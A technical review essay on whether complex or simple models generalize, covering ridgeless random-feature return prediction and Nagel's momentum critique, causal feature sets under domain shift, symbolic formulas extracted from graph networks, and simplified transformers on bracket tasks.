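In the six-dataset study, 68 years of US share returns were too few to show whether a small or a large model predicted them better. By contrast, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict the same market better than small models, which "severely understate return predictability". Their most striking model estimates 12,000 coefficients from 12 months of data.

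### From 15 predictors to 12,000 features

The target is the monthly return of a broad US share index above the Treasury-bill rate, from 1926 to 2020. The 15 predictors are the previous month's market return and 14 standard series, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and the Treasury-bill rate. To get more features without more data, Kelly and colleagues used random Fourier features. They drew 15 random weights from a bell curve, collected them in a vector $\omega$, and turned the month's predictors $x_t$ into the pair

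$$\sin(2\,\omega\cdot x_t),\qquad \cos(2\,\omega\cdot x_t).$$

Each draw of $\omega$ adds another pair of features, so 6,000 draws give 12,000 features. A weighted sum of enough of these waves can approximate almost any smooth function of the predictors.

They used ridge regression to fit the features to the last 12 months of returns, with penalties $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1,000, and forecast the next month's return. The trading rule sets the position in the index equal to the forecast, so the strategy earns the forecast times the actual return. They then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process.

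With 12 features and 12 observations, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and those coefficients are usually extreme. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit exactly. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, ridge regression picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, a limit known as ridgeless regression. *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of slides by Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, explains why adding features can then help. With more exact fits to choose from, ridge regression can find one with smaller coefficients, so its forecasts vary less, even with almost no penalty.

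Kelly and colleagues also proved that, with suitable shrinkage, a strategy's performance generally rises with the number of features. The theorem covers models that capture only part of the true relationship, so each added feature improves the approximation. It does not apply when the analyst already has the correct small model, but they argue that no analyst has one.

### Returns, Sharpe ratios and R-squared

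An earlier set of slides by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, also called *The Virtue of Complexity*, reports an annual Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) of about 0.4 for the largest models. Most of the return was alpha, the part that exposure to the market doesn't explain, with a t-statistic of 2.9 (a value above about 2 is unlikely to be luck). The strategy almost never bet on the market falling, and it cut its position to nearly zero before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period.

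The slides also state that the Sharpe ratio nearly doubled relative to buying and holding the index. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the models on the same data in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, and their figures don't match this claim. The last three rows of the table follow the original set-up, which has no intercept.

| Strategy, 1931–2020 | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic of alpha against the market | The same, also allowing for the 12-month average |
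|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the index | 0.51 | – | – |
| Forecast = average of the last 12 months | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| 15 predictors, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 0.46 | 2.75 | 0.56 |
| 12,000 features, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| 12,000 features, ridgeless | 0.40 | 2.96 | 1.88 |

A strategy with a lower Sharpe ratio than the index can still be useful if it gains at different times, so alpha matters here. But a heavily penalised regression on the 15 original predictors had the same Sharpe ratio as the one on 12,000 features, and a plain average of past returns came close. The profits also came mostly from the early decades. From 1975 to 2020, the index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.56, while the two large models had ratios of 0.39 and 0.33 and no significant alpha.

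The forecasts themselves were poor. In a version with an intercept, Guo and colleagues found that the ridgeless model had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of −0.01, so its squared error was about 1% higher than that of the 12-month average. With $\lambda=1{,}000$, the two errors were equal.

A forecast can make money and still have a negative $R^2$. Compared with always forecasting zero, a forecast $f$ of the return $r$ lowers the average squared error by $2E[fr]-E[f^2]$, where $E[fr]$ is the average profit from taking a position of size $f$. If the forecasts point the right way but are much too large, $E[f^2]$ exceeds $2E[fr]$ and the $R^2$ is negative. Halving every forecast can make the $R^2$ positive without changing the Sharpe ratio, because it halves both the average profit and the standard deviation of profits. So Kelly and colleagues are right that $R^2$ is a poor guide to a strategy's value,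 but the Sharpe ratio does not show how the model arrived at its positions.

### Why the forecast is an average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, set out to explain those positions. Let $S$ be the table of features for the $T$ training months, one row per month, and let $r$ be the returns that followed. An exact fit satisfies $S\beta=r$. The smallest such $\beta$ must be a weighted sum of the rows, $\beta=S'a$, since any part at right angles to every row would add to its size without changing the fit. Substituting gives $SS'a=r$, so $a=(SS')^{-1}r$. The forecast for a month with features $s$ is then

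$$s'\beta=\underbrace{s'S'(SS')^{-1}}_{w'}\,r .$$

Thus 12,000 coefficients reduce to 12 weights, one for each past return.

The weights depend on products between the features of pairs of months. For random Fourier features these have a simple form. Because $\sin a\sin b+\cos a\cos b=\cos(a-b)$, the product for months with predictors $x$ and $x'$ is, after rescaling, the average of $\cos(2\omega\cdot(x-x'))$ over the random draws. With many draws it approaches

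$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\big(-2\,\|x-x'\|^2\big),$$

which is 1 for identical months and falls towards 0 as they differ. The model therefore forecasts by averaging past returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's.

With many decades of data, it is sensible to forecast returns by finding earlier times when, say, the dividend-price ratio was near its present level and averaging what happened next. But the ratio moves slowly, so within a 12-month window the most similar month is usually the last one. Recent returns then get the largest weights, and the strategy buys after the market has risen, which traders call momentum. When the predictors are volatile, all the months in the window look less alike, so every weight shrinks and the strategy holds less. Nagel concludes that the model is a momentum strategy with positions scaled inversely to predictor volatility.

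Kelly and colleagues also divided each feature by its standard deviation within the window, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Nagel found that adding a constant to the similarities almost fully corrects for this. With that change, the weights on the latest return correlated 0.99 with those of the real model, and the forecasts correlated 0.93.

### A three-month example

Take a window of three months and ignore the rescaling. Suppose the similarity between two months is 0.4 if they are adjacent, 0.3 if they are two months apart and 0.2 if they are three months apart. The weights on the latest, middle and oldest returns solve

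$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.3\\0.4&1&0.4\\0.3&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\\w_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.3\\0.2\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives about 0.33, 0.15 and 0.04. If the three returns were +3%, −1% and +2%, latest first, the forecast is about 0.9%.

If the variance of the predictors' movements doubles, squared distances also double, so each similarity is squared, to 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04. The weights fall to about 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02. The same three returns now give a forecast of about 0.4%, so the strategy holds less than half as much of the index.

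The matrix and the right-hand side contain only predictors, so if the market began to reverse and good months tended to precede bad ones, the weights would stay positive and the strategy would keep buying after rises. The weights on past outcomes depend only on the predictors in every linear regression, and such regressions can still learn a relationship if their training examples differ enough to reveal it. Slow-moving series rarely vary that much over 12 consecutive months.

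### Testing the explanation on reversed returns

Nagel turned the explanation into a trading rule. It gives the latest return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. Measured against the market, the rule had an information ratio (alpha divided by the standard deviation of the returns that the market doesn't explain) of 0.388, compared with 0.255 for the 12,000-feature model. Controlling for exposure to the rule removed about two thirds of the model's alpha, and the rest was not significant.

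Nagel's explanation also covers why the model's positions in the market shrank before recessions. Kelly and colleagues saw this as something the model had learned, but Nagel attributes it to the predictors having become more volatile.

Nagel's explanation also implies that if returns reversed, the model should follow the same strategy and lose money. Neither he nor Kelly and colleagues had used data like this to build the explanation. To test it, Nagel added artificial monthly shocks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, to the actual returns. A shock of +10 points lowered the return in each of the next two months by 2 points. He then refitted the model in the usual way.

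| Information ratio against the market | Actual returns | Returns with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 random features | 0.255 | −0.193 |
| Similarity formula | 0.306 | −0.185 |
| Momentum rule | 0.388 | −0.432 |

The model lost money, as predicted. This is stronger evidence than zero profit would have been, because any method might fail to find a pattern in 12 months with such large shocks, and a model that had learned nothing should have earned roughly nothing. This one bet in the wrong direction. However, the loss has a t-statistic of only −1.8, so the case depends on the derivation as much as on this result.

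This is an out-of-distribution test of an explanation, because the predictors stayed almost the same while their relation to returns changed. A short formula correctly predicted how a dense model would fail. The similarity formula was more faithful to the model than the momentum rule, and its estimate of the loss was close. The momentum rule's average loss was also similar to the model's, but the rule's returns were much steadier, which made its information ratio too negative. Even a good short explanation left out part of the model's behaviour, and the longer formula that captured nearly all of it is harder to read.

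### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, argue that the critiques have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, which is the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which is roughly how freely the fitted model can follow the data. Ridgeless regression limits effective complexity by favouring small coefficients, an effect they call implicit regularisation.

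This answers the objection that a model with a thousand parameters per observation must overfit badly. It doesn't answer Nagel, who agrees that shrinkage tames the model and asks what the tamed model does. It also makes "complexity" an odd name for the benefit. Guo and colleagues measured effective complexity by the degrees of freedom of a ridge regression with an intercept,

$$1+\sum_j\frac{d_j}{d_j+\lambda},$$

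where the $d_j$ are the variances of the features along their principal components. When they chose the penalty by validation within each 12-month window, the median was about 2.5. In nearly half of the months, validation picked the largest penalty available, which leaves little more than an intercept.

Another part of the reply is that a model trained on a finite sample can miss much of the predictability that exists, so a low $R^2$ doesn't show that returns are unpredictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) builds on this idea to estimate a lower bound on true predictability, using up to 20,000 random features. This is a fair explanation of why a good model might forecast badly, but Nagel's puzzle is how a model could do so well after seeing 12 observations.

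He quantified that puzzle by assuming that all the features are unrelated and all of them matter. The smallest exact fit can contain only directions that appear in the training months, so with 12 months and 12,000 features it captures on average 0.1% of the squared size of the true coefficients. The annual Sharpe ratio would be about 0.017 with the amount of noise that Kelly and colleagues assumed in their illustrations, and about 0.10 with no noise, still far below the reported 0.4. Real features built from 15 series are strongly related, so the true coefficients could lie along fewer directions and be easier to estimate. However, Nagel points out that slow-moving predictors make learning harder, because a short window covers very little of their range. Fallahgoul (2025) used learning theory to reach a similar conclusion, that success with so few observations must come from simple patterns.

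The most direct part of the reply is a placebo test in which Kelly and Malamud replaced the predictors with artificial series that were equally persistent but unrelated to returns. The strategy stopped working, whereas the artificial series should have worked too if persistence alone produced the profits. Nagel objected that these series had constant volatility, so the test also removed volatility timing. He made his own series by randomly flipping the sign of each monthly surprise in each predictor while keeping its size. This destroyed most of the information in the predictors but preserved their calm and turbulent periods. With these series, the information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228.

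The two placebo tests are consistent with each other if the profits require volatility timing. Despite these results, predictor volatility may well be useful for forecasting, but the model would have used it in the same way if it were not.

*Virtue of Complexity*, a set of seminar slides by 양 (2025) that summarises the exchange, lists two further answers to Nagel. The first is that a model naturally fails if someone changes only the returns, because its predictors no longer suit the target. Nagel responds that the predictors include last month's market return, which is what a model would need to detect reversals. The second answer is that Nagel's momentum rule is a distillation of the complex model. Nobody was using that rule beforehand, so the complex model may still have led researchers to a profitable strategy. This is a reasonable defence of the model's practical value, but it implies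 that a simple rule can replace the model, and it doesn't show that the model learned the rule from returns.

### Other objections

Kelly and colleagues left out the intercept, the constant in a regression that normally accounts for the average return. Guo and colleagues argue that the features acted as an intercept instead, since they hardly vary within 12 months and a weighted sum of them is almost constant. When they subtracted each feature's average, still without an intercept, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.40 to 0.18 for the ridgeless model and from 0.46 to 0.12 with $\lambda=1{,}000$. In a version with an intercept, the strategies' returns had correlations of 0.86 and 0.97 with those of a strategy based on the 12-month average. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, likewise found that with a large penalty the forecasts had a correlation of 97.5% with that average.

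The average explains the original version less well. The correlations there were only 0.38 and 0.50, and some alpha remained with t-statistics just under 2, as the last column of the first table shows. Nagel's rule, which includes volatility, seems to better describe the model that Kelly and colleagues published.

Buncic argued that small models do as well as large ones if the analyst includes an intercept and averages the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is in effect a large one. That is true, and model averages also forecast well in the economic datasets, but if such averages count as large models, it is hard to say what result would count against complexity. Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that measurement error in the predictors can cancel the benefit of more features. Kelly and Malamud answered that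 enough added noise will make any model fail.

A simpler check is to lengthen the training window, since more data should help if the model learns real relationships. In Nagel's tests, the information ratio fell from 0.255 with 12 months of data to 0.161 with 60 and 0.155 with 120. The drop isn't decisive, because old data can mislead the model if the market has changed. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) derives an error bound with separate terms for a model that is too simple, for limited data and for change over time, and the best window depends on all three.

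The same research group has reported gains from complexity for bonds, currencies, commodities and foreign shares. Its study of individual US stocks, by Didisheim and colleagues, is stronger evidence because it found higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of data than with 12. Nagel sees this as a sign that those models learn something real. He also expects large models with suitable shrinkage to beat arbitrarily small ones in general, but he objects to learning so much from so few observations.

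### Many candidates, few factors

Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, used the stock-level setting to argue that the debate mixes up two kinds of sparsity. Capacity sparsity limits how many candidate features a model may consider. Factor sparsity means that only a few candidates carry risk premia, the extra average returns investors earn for bearing particular risks. A researcher could therefore search a huge set of candidates and still end up with a small model.

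They built random features from 130 characteristics of US companies. Each feature defines a factor, a portfolio that holds more of the stocks with high values of the feature. They combined the factors into one portfolio using 60 months of data, choosing among the solutions that fit those months exactly. Ridgeless regression picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights and uses every factor. Basis pursuit, the limit of the lasso as its penalty approaches zero, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights and uses at most 60 factors.

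In returns from 1993 to 2023, the dense portfolio's Sharpe ratio levelled off as the number of candidate factors grew, while the sparse portfolio's kept rising and eventually overtook it. The sparse portfolio was slightly more volatile but earned more on average, and at the highest complexity it did better in nearly every month. It used only 31 to 33 factors at all high levels of complexity.

They put the crossover at about 2,000 candidates per month of training data. But they also give the largest number of candidates as 30,000, which is only 500 per month in a 60-month window, so one of the figures must be wrong. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which forecasts the whole market, used 50 features per observation and did not test larger sets. It cites the 2024 results of Kelly and colleagues as showing no practical benefit from using more. If that reading is right, the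 gain from much larger sets may be specific to sparse selection or to individual stocks.

The count of 31 to 33 is also weaker evidence of factor sparsity than it looks. Basis pursuit selects a small number of factors whether or not the true model is sparse, and a stable count doesn't mean that the same factors recur. Matching 60 monthly targets exactly would normally take 60 nonzero weights, so the lower count suggests that the computed solutions fit only approximately, as a lasso with a small penalty would. The factors are random wave-shaped functions of 130 characteristics, and each of the 20 repetitions drew new ones. The results support sparse selection as a way to build a profitable portfolio, but an economist could not read the selected factors as a list of the risks that investors are paid to bear.

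## Small feature sets in new domains: social data and a physics formula

Researchers can control how test data differ from training data by holding out a whole group of people or a whole range of a physical quantity, whereas forecasters who test a model on later data cannot choose what changes in the meantime. Two studies that held out data this way reached opposite results about small models. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, trained prediction models on some groups of Americans and tested them on others. Models that used every available feature beat models that used only a few likely causes. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extracted a short formula from a neural network and found that it was much more accurate than the network outside the range used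 for fitting.

### Why causes should carry over

The case for a small set of causes comes from the theory of causal models. Suppose a rule produces the outcome from its direct causes plus some noise. A model that has learned this rule will still be right in a population where the causes have different values, as long as the rule is the same. A model that relies on other features has no such guarantee. For example, symptoms can predict an illness well, but they would stop predicting it if a new treatment suppressed them, even if the same people fell ill.

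In a precise version, $X$ stands for all the features, $Y$ for the outcome and $\ell$ for the prediction error. The coefficients of the true rule, which give weight only to causes, solve

$$\theta_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q}\;E_Q\big[\ell(Y,f_\theta(X))\big],$$

where $Q$ runs over every distribution that someone could create by setting the features to arbitrary values while leaving the rule for $Y$ alone. No other model has a smaller worst-case error.

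The result assumes that the data contain all the direct causes and that the new domain changes only the features. It is also a worst-case guarantee, so a model that also uses symptoms can be far more accurate when the change is mild. Nastl and Hardt doubted that the theorem's assumptions hold in ordinary datasets, but did not dispute the theorem itself.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

They used 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, a benchmark for testing models on changed populations. For each task, they trained models on some groups and tested them on another. Six of the tasks show the range.

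| Outcome to predict | Training domain | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | white respondents | other respondents | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income above $56,000 | US outside New England | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | people with a high school diploma | people without one | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting for president | US outside the South | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
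| Death in hospital | patients not on Medicare | patients on Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Correct answer in an online learning tool | about 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. For diabetes, these features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set contains the causal features plus those that may affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. Body weight is an example, since obesity raises the risk of diabetes and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Anti-causal features are consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure, which diabetes can cause.

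They then trained about 42,000 models, from ensembles of decision trees to neural networks, and tuned them only on data from the training domain. In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both domains, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set in all 16. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

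The models using only causal features were weaker, and they rarely lost less accuracy in a new domain. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal ones. The causal set had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where it predicted the more common answer every time.

Five tasks had anti-causal features, which in theory are among the riskiest. Models using only these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

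### Where the gain came from

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on eight of these datasets, using the same feature groups. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first in the training domain and then in the new one.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
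| Plain neural network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 → 69.6 | 83.8 → 73.5 | 78.4 → 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 → 61.2 | 68.2 → 63.0 | 71.2 → 64.9 |
| VREx | 54.4 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 59.7 → 63.1 |

Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training domain, while IRM and VREx look for relations that stay the same across training domains. All three did worse in the new domains than XGBoost, which pools the training data.

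With XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal set raised accuracy in the new domains by 6.8 points, and adding all the remaining features raised it by another 0.3. For three of the five methods, accuracy in the new domains was slightly higher with the arguably causal set than with the full one. Those differences may not mean much, because they are about a point or less and Reddy and colleagues averaged over random settings of each method instead of tuning it.

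However, the arguably causal set contains 25 of the 28 features in the food stamps task and 42 of the 46 in the hospital readmission task. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against keeping only a handful of undisputed causes, but weak evidence that features with no causal role add much. For income, the causal set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. It leaves out education and occupation because income can affect both, but no method could predict income well without them.

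### Were the features really causes?

Nastl and Hardt expected some mistakes in their sorting, so they checked whether dropping any one causal feature would change the result. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set in a new domain came from the online learning task, and all of them lacked the feature that recorded which skill a question tested, such as rounding. The skill surely affects whether a student answers correctly, but its distribution differed greatly between the training schools and the new ones. So the one clear gain from a smaller set came from dropping a cause. Better subsets could still exist among those not tested, since the 23 features in the income task alone have about 8 million subsets.

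Algorithms that try to infer causes from data did not help either. One of them, the PC algorithm, found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. It listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses cause and effect.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the datasets do not meet the conditions of the theory. They pointed to Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many of the features with the largest changes were classed by Nastl and Hardt as causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, while many non-causal features had a nearly stable relation to the outcome. A complete causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so either the classification of features is wrong or the data lack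 some of the causes.

This explains the result, and Nastl and Hardt themselves said that the assumptions probably fail in such data. It is less useful as advice, because measuring these changes takes labelled data from the new domain, and someone about to use a model there often has none. If experts who consult the research literature cannot pick features with stable effects, the theorem gives little reason to prefer their selection.

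### How strong must the shift be?

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal model wins. The outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b\cdot\mathbf r+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is a cause and the vector $\mathbf r$ stands in for features that merely correlate with the outcome. In training $s=1$. In the new domain they either kept $s=1$ or reversed the relation with $s=-1$. The model with all features was better in the first case and the model with only $x$ in the second.

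A short calculation gives the break-even point. Suppose the features are unrelated and have variance 1, as does the noise, and let $B$ be the sum of the squared entries of $\mathbf b$. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors in the new domain are

$$\text{all features: }1+(1-s)^2B,\qquad \text{only }x\text{: }1+s^2B.$$

They are equal at $s=\tfrac12$. The causal model is better only if the other features lose more than half of their relation to the outcome. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, the model using all features did better unless the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

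They describe a medical case in which a relation could fail that badly. Researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospitals had a policy of sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. A model trained on those records therefore treats asthma as a sign of low risk. Sending these patients home based on its predictions would deprive them of the treatment that made them look safe. Moving an income model from the rest of the country to New England is a much milder change.

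### Causes that nobody measured

Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of extra features to hidden confounders, which are unmeasured factors that affect both the features and the outcome. For instance, a state's economic policy may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. When such a factor differs between domains, the measured causes no longer predict the outcome in the same way. A feature with no effect on the outcome can then help predict it because it carries information about the hidden factor.

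Suppose $y=x+u$, where $x$ is a measured cause and $u$ is a hidden one with mean 0 and variance 1. For simplicity, $u$ is unrelated to $x$. A second feature is $z=u+e$, where $e$ is noise with variance 0.25. The best model using only $x$ has a squared error of 1, while the best model using both features predicts $x+0.8z$ and has an error of 0.2. If the mean of $u$ rises by 2 in a new domain, the first error rises to 5 and the second to only 0.36. The larger model is safer here even though $z$ causes nothing, provided that $z$ still tracks $u$.

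The income task fits this account. Accuracy in New England fell when Nastl and Hardt removed marital status, insurance through an employer or the survey year. They regard these features as clues to a person's economic circumstances or to the state of the economy.

The direct evidence for hidden confounders is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much information the domain gives about the outcome once the features are known. For a yes-or-no outcome, this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit, yet seven of their eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13, so something is wrong with the estimates or their scale. The relation between features and outcome can also change without a hidden factor. States have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the rule that produces the outcome may differ between them. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists expect this kind of variation. For example,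 smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

A few labelled examples from the new domain could make causal knowledge more useful. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new population has a different skin tone, which changes how the first symptom appears and may change the second. An analyst could train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the second symptom, then use the labelled examples to choose between them.

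They proved for linear regression that such a choice can succeed if the candidates' errors in the new domain differ by at least about $\log(M)/n$, where $M$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of new examples. The proof also requires ample data from the old domain and a limited change in the features. When the errors differ by less, no method can choose reliably. Large shifts widen the difference, so partial causal knowledge helps most when the domains differ a lot.

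### From a graph network to a formula

Cranmer and colleagues worked on physical systems, where a short law was much more likely to exist. They started with a graph network, a neural network for objects that affect one another. For each pair of linked objects, one function computes a message, a list of up to 100 numbers. The network adds up the messages arriving at an object, and a second function turns the sum into a prediction. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the net force on a body is the sum of the forces from all the others.

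They penalized the absolute values of the messages, as the lasso does with coefficients, so that only a few components would vary much. To see what those components represented, they trained networks on simulated particles with known forces. They kept as many components as the simulation had dimensions, two or three, and compared them with the true forces. For springs and two gravity-like forces, the true forces explained at least 97% of the variation in the messages, compared with under 4% in a network without the penalty.

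The penalty failed for electrically charged particles, where the figure was below 1%. A network built with only two or three message components reached about 95% or more on the same data. Sparsity training therefore did not reliably find the force, even when a simple law existed.

Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits data. The program combines arithmetic operations at random, keeps the formulas that are accurate and simple, and varies those further. It returns the best formula at each level of complexity. From these, they picked the one with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity.

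The network makes this search feasible by splitting the problem. If each of its two functions has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search must cover $10^{18}$ combinations, while two separate searches cover only two billion. At the end, they put the formulas in place of the network's functions and refitted the constants to the data. For springs in two dimensions, the search found approximately

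$$(0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y)\Big(1-\frac1r\Big),$$

where $r$ is the distance between two particles and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are its horizontal and vertical parts. This is the correct spring force measured along a slanted axis. The network had no reason to use the same axes as the physicists.

### The dark-matter test

For a problem without a known answer, they used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. The task was to predict a halo's overdensity $\delta$, the relative excess of matter around it, from its own properties and those of its neighbours. The messages of the trained network had only one informative component, and the search produced

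$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}},$$

where $M$ is mass, $r$ is position and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. Heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less. The formula's average absolute error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

They then hid every halo with $\delta$ above 1, about 20% of the data, and repeated the whole process. The search found a formula of the same form.

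| Model | Average error, $\delta\le 1$ (used for fitting) | Average error, $\delta>1$ (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was 28% less accurate than the network on the familiar range and 37% more accurate on the new one. A researcher who looked only at ordinary test data would have chosen the network. The evidence comes from one split of one simulation, and Cranmer and colleagues had already seen the formula from the full data when they ran the test.

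The formula describes the halos better than it describes the network. On the held-out range, the average errors of the formula and the network differ by 0.053, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. Someone who used the formula to explain the network would have missed much of the network's failure on dense halos. Refitting the constants to the data rather than to the network's output made sense for astronomy, but it made the formula a worse explanation of the network.

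### When a formula extrapolates

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and beyond their training data they continue the outermost piece in a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* by Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) builds on this to claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its form is equivalent to the process that generated the data, and that a close fit inside the training range is not enough. In one of their examples, a small network fitted to $x^2$ has some error almost everywhere inside the training range, and the error grows outside it because the network's output is linear there and $x^2$ is not.

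By this standard, being short and symbolic is not enough. For example, the formula $x-x^3/6$ matches $\sin x$ to within 0.01 between 0 and 1, but at $x=5$ it gives about −15.8, while the true value is about −0.96. A straight line that continues the sine curve from $x=1$ would give about 3.0, which is also wrong but much closer. A formula of the wrong form can therefore extrapolate worse than a network.

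The criterion requires exactness, so it is too strict as a test of usefulness. The dark-matter formula was not exact even on the data used to fit it, yet its error grew by only a tenth on the held-out halos. A roughly correct formula can still work to some extent outside its training data, though nothing in that data shows how far. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) report successes from combining networks with explicit rules, such as adding longer numbers than those seen in training. They too say the benefit depends on whether the rules remain valid in the new setting, as the rules of addition certainly do.

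### Why the results differed

The causal sets were small because they excluded most of the measurements. The dark-matter formula left out the halos' velocities but kept the mass and position of every linked neighbour. Much of its brevity came from combining these in a single sum with seven constants.

Missing measurements also reduce accuracy in physics. When Cranmer and colleagues repeated the search without the masses, using only positions and velocities, the best formula had an error of 0.120, hardly better than the hand-designed one. Mass was available because the data came from a simulation, whereas the income survey has no record of a person's local job market or family wealth.

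The shifts also differed. Gravity works the same way in dense and sparse halos, so a formula of roughly the right form can apply to both. Between states or patient groups, the relationship between features and outcomes may change along with the mix of people, and if it does, a short model of the old relationship has no advantage. A closer physical counterpart to that change would be a simulated universe with different cosmological constants, where the formula's seven fitted numbers might no longer hold even if its form did.

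## Simplified versions of small transformers tested on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation of a network has to match the network, unlike Cranmer and colleagues' final formula, which came from a network but was fitted to the halos. Researchers often look for an explanation by studying a simplified copy of the network, such as one that keeps only the few directions in which its activations vary most. They usually check that the copy gives the same outputs as the original on familiar data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether it still does on unfamiliar data. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks where they could control what was new in the inputs.

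### Bracket sequences

The main task used Dyck languages, sets of balanced bracket sequences such as `([])[]`. The model reads a sequence from left to right and predicts what can come next. To predict a closing bracket, it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type.

The structure of a sequence is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their types. Its depth is the largest number of brackets open at once. In the scaled-down examples below, the training data contain only `([])[]`.

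| Test set | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | only the types of bracket | `{()}{}` |
| Unseen structure | the pattern | `[(){}]` |
| Unseen structure, longer | the pattern and the length | `([])[](){}` |
| Unseen depth | the number of brackets open at once | `([{}])` |

A model that has learned the matching rule can handle all four, while one that has memorised patterns can handle only the first. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to complete computer code and tested them on programming languages not in the training data.

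### Three ways to simplify attention

A transformer moves information between positions in the text through attention heads. At position $i$, a head computes a vector called a query, $q_i$, and compares it with a key, $k_j$, from each position $j$ up to $i$. Apart from a fixed scaling, position $j$ gets the weight

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)},$$

and the head outputs a weighted average of information from those positions. A bracket model can use such a head to look up the bracket that needs closing.

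To make a low-rank copy, researchers collect keys and queries and apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to them. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. The copy keeps the first $r$ directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V_r$, and computes attention weights from $V_r^\top q_i$ and $V_r^\top k_j$.

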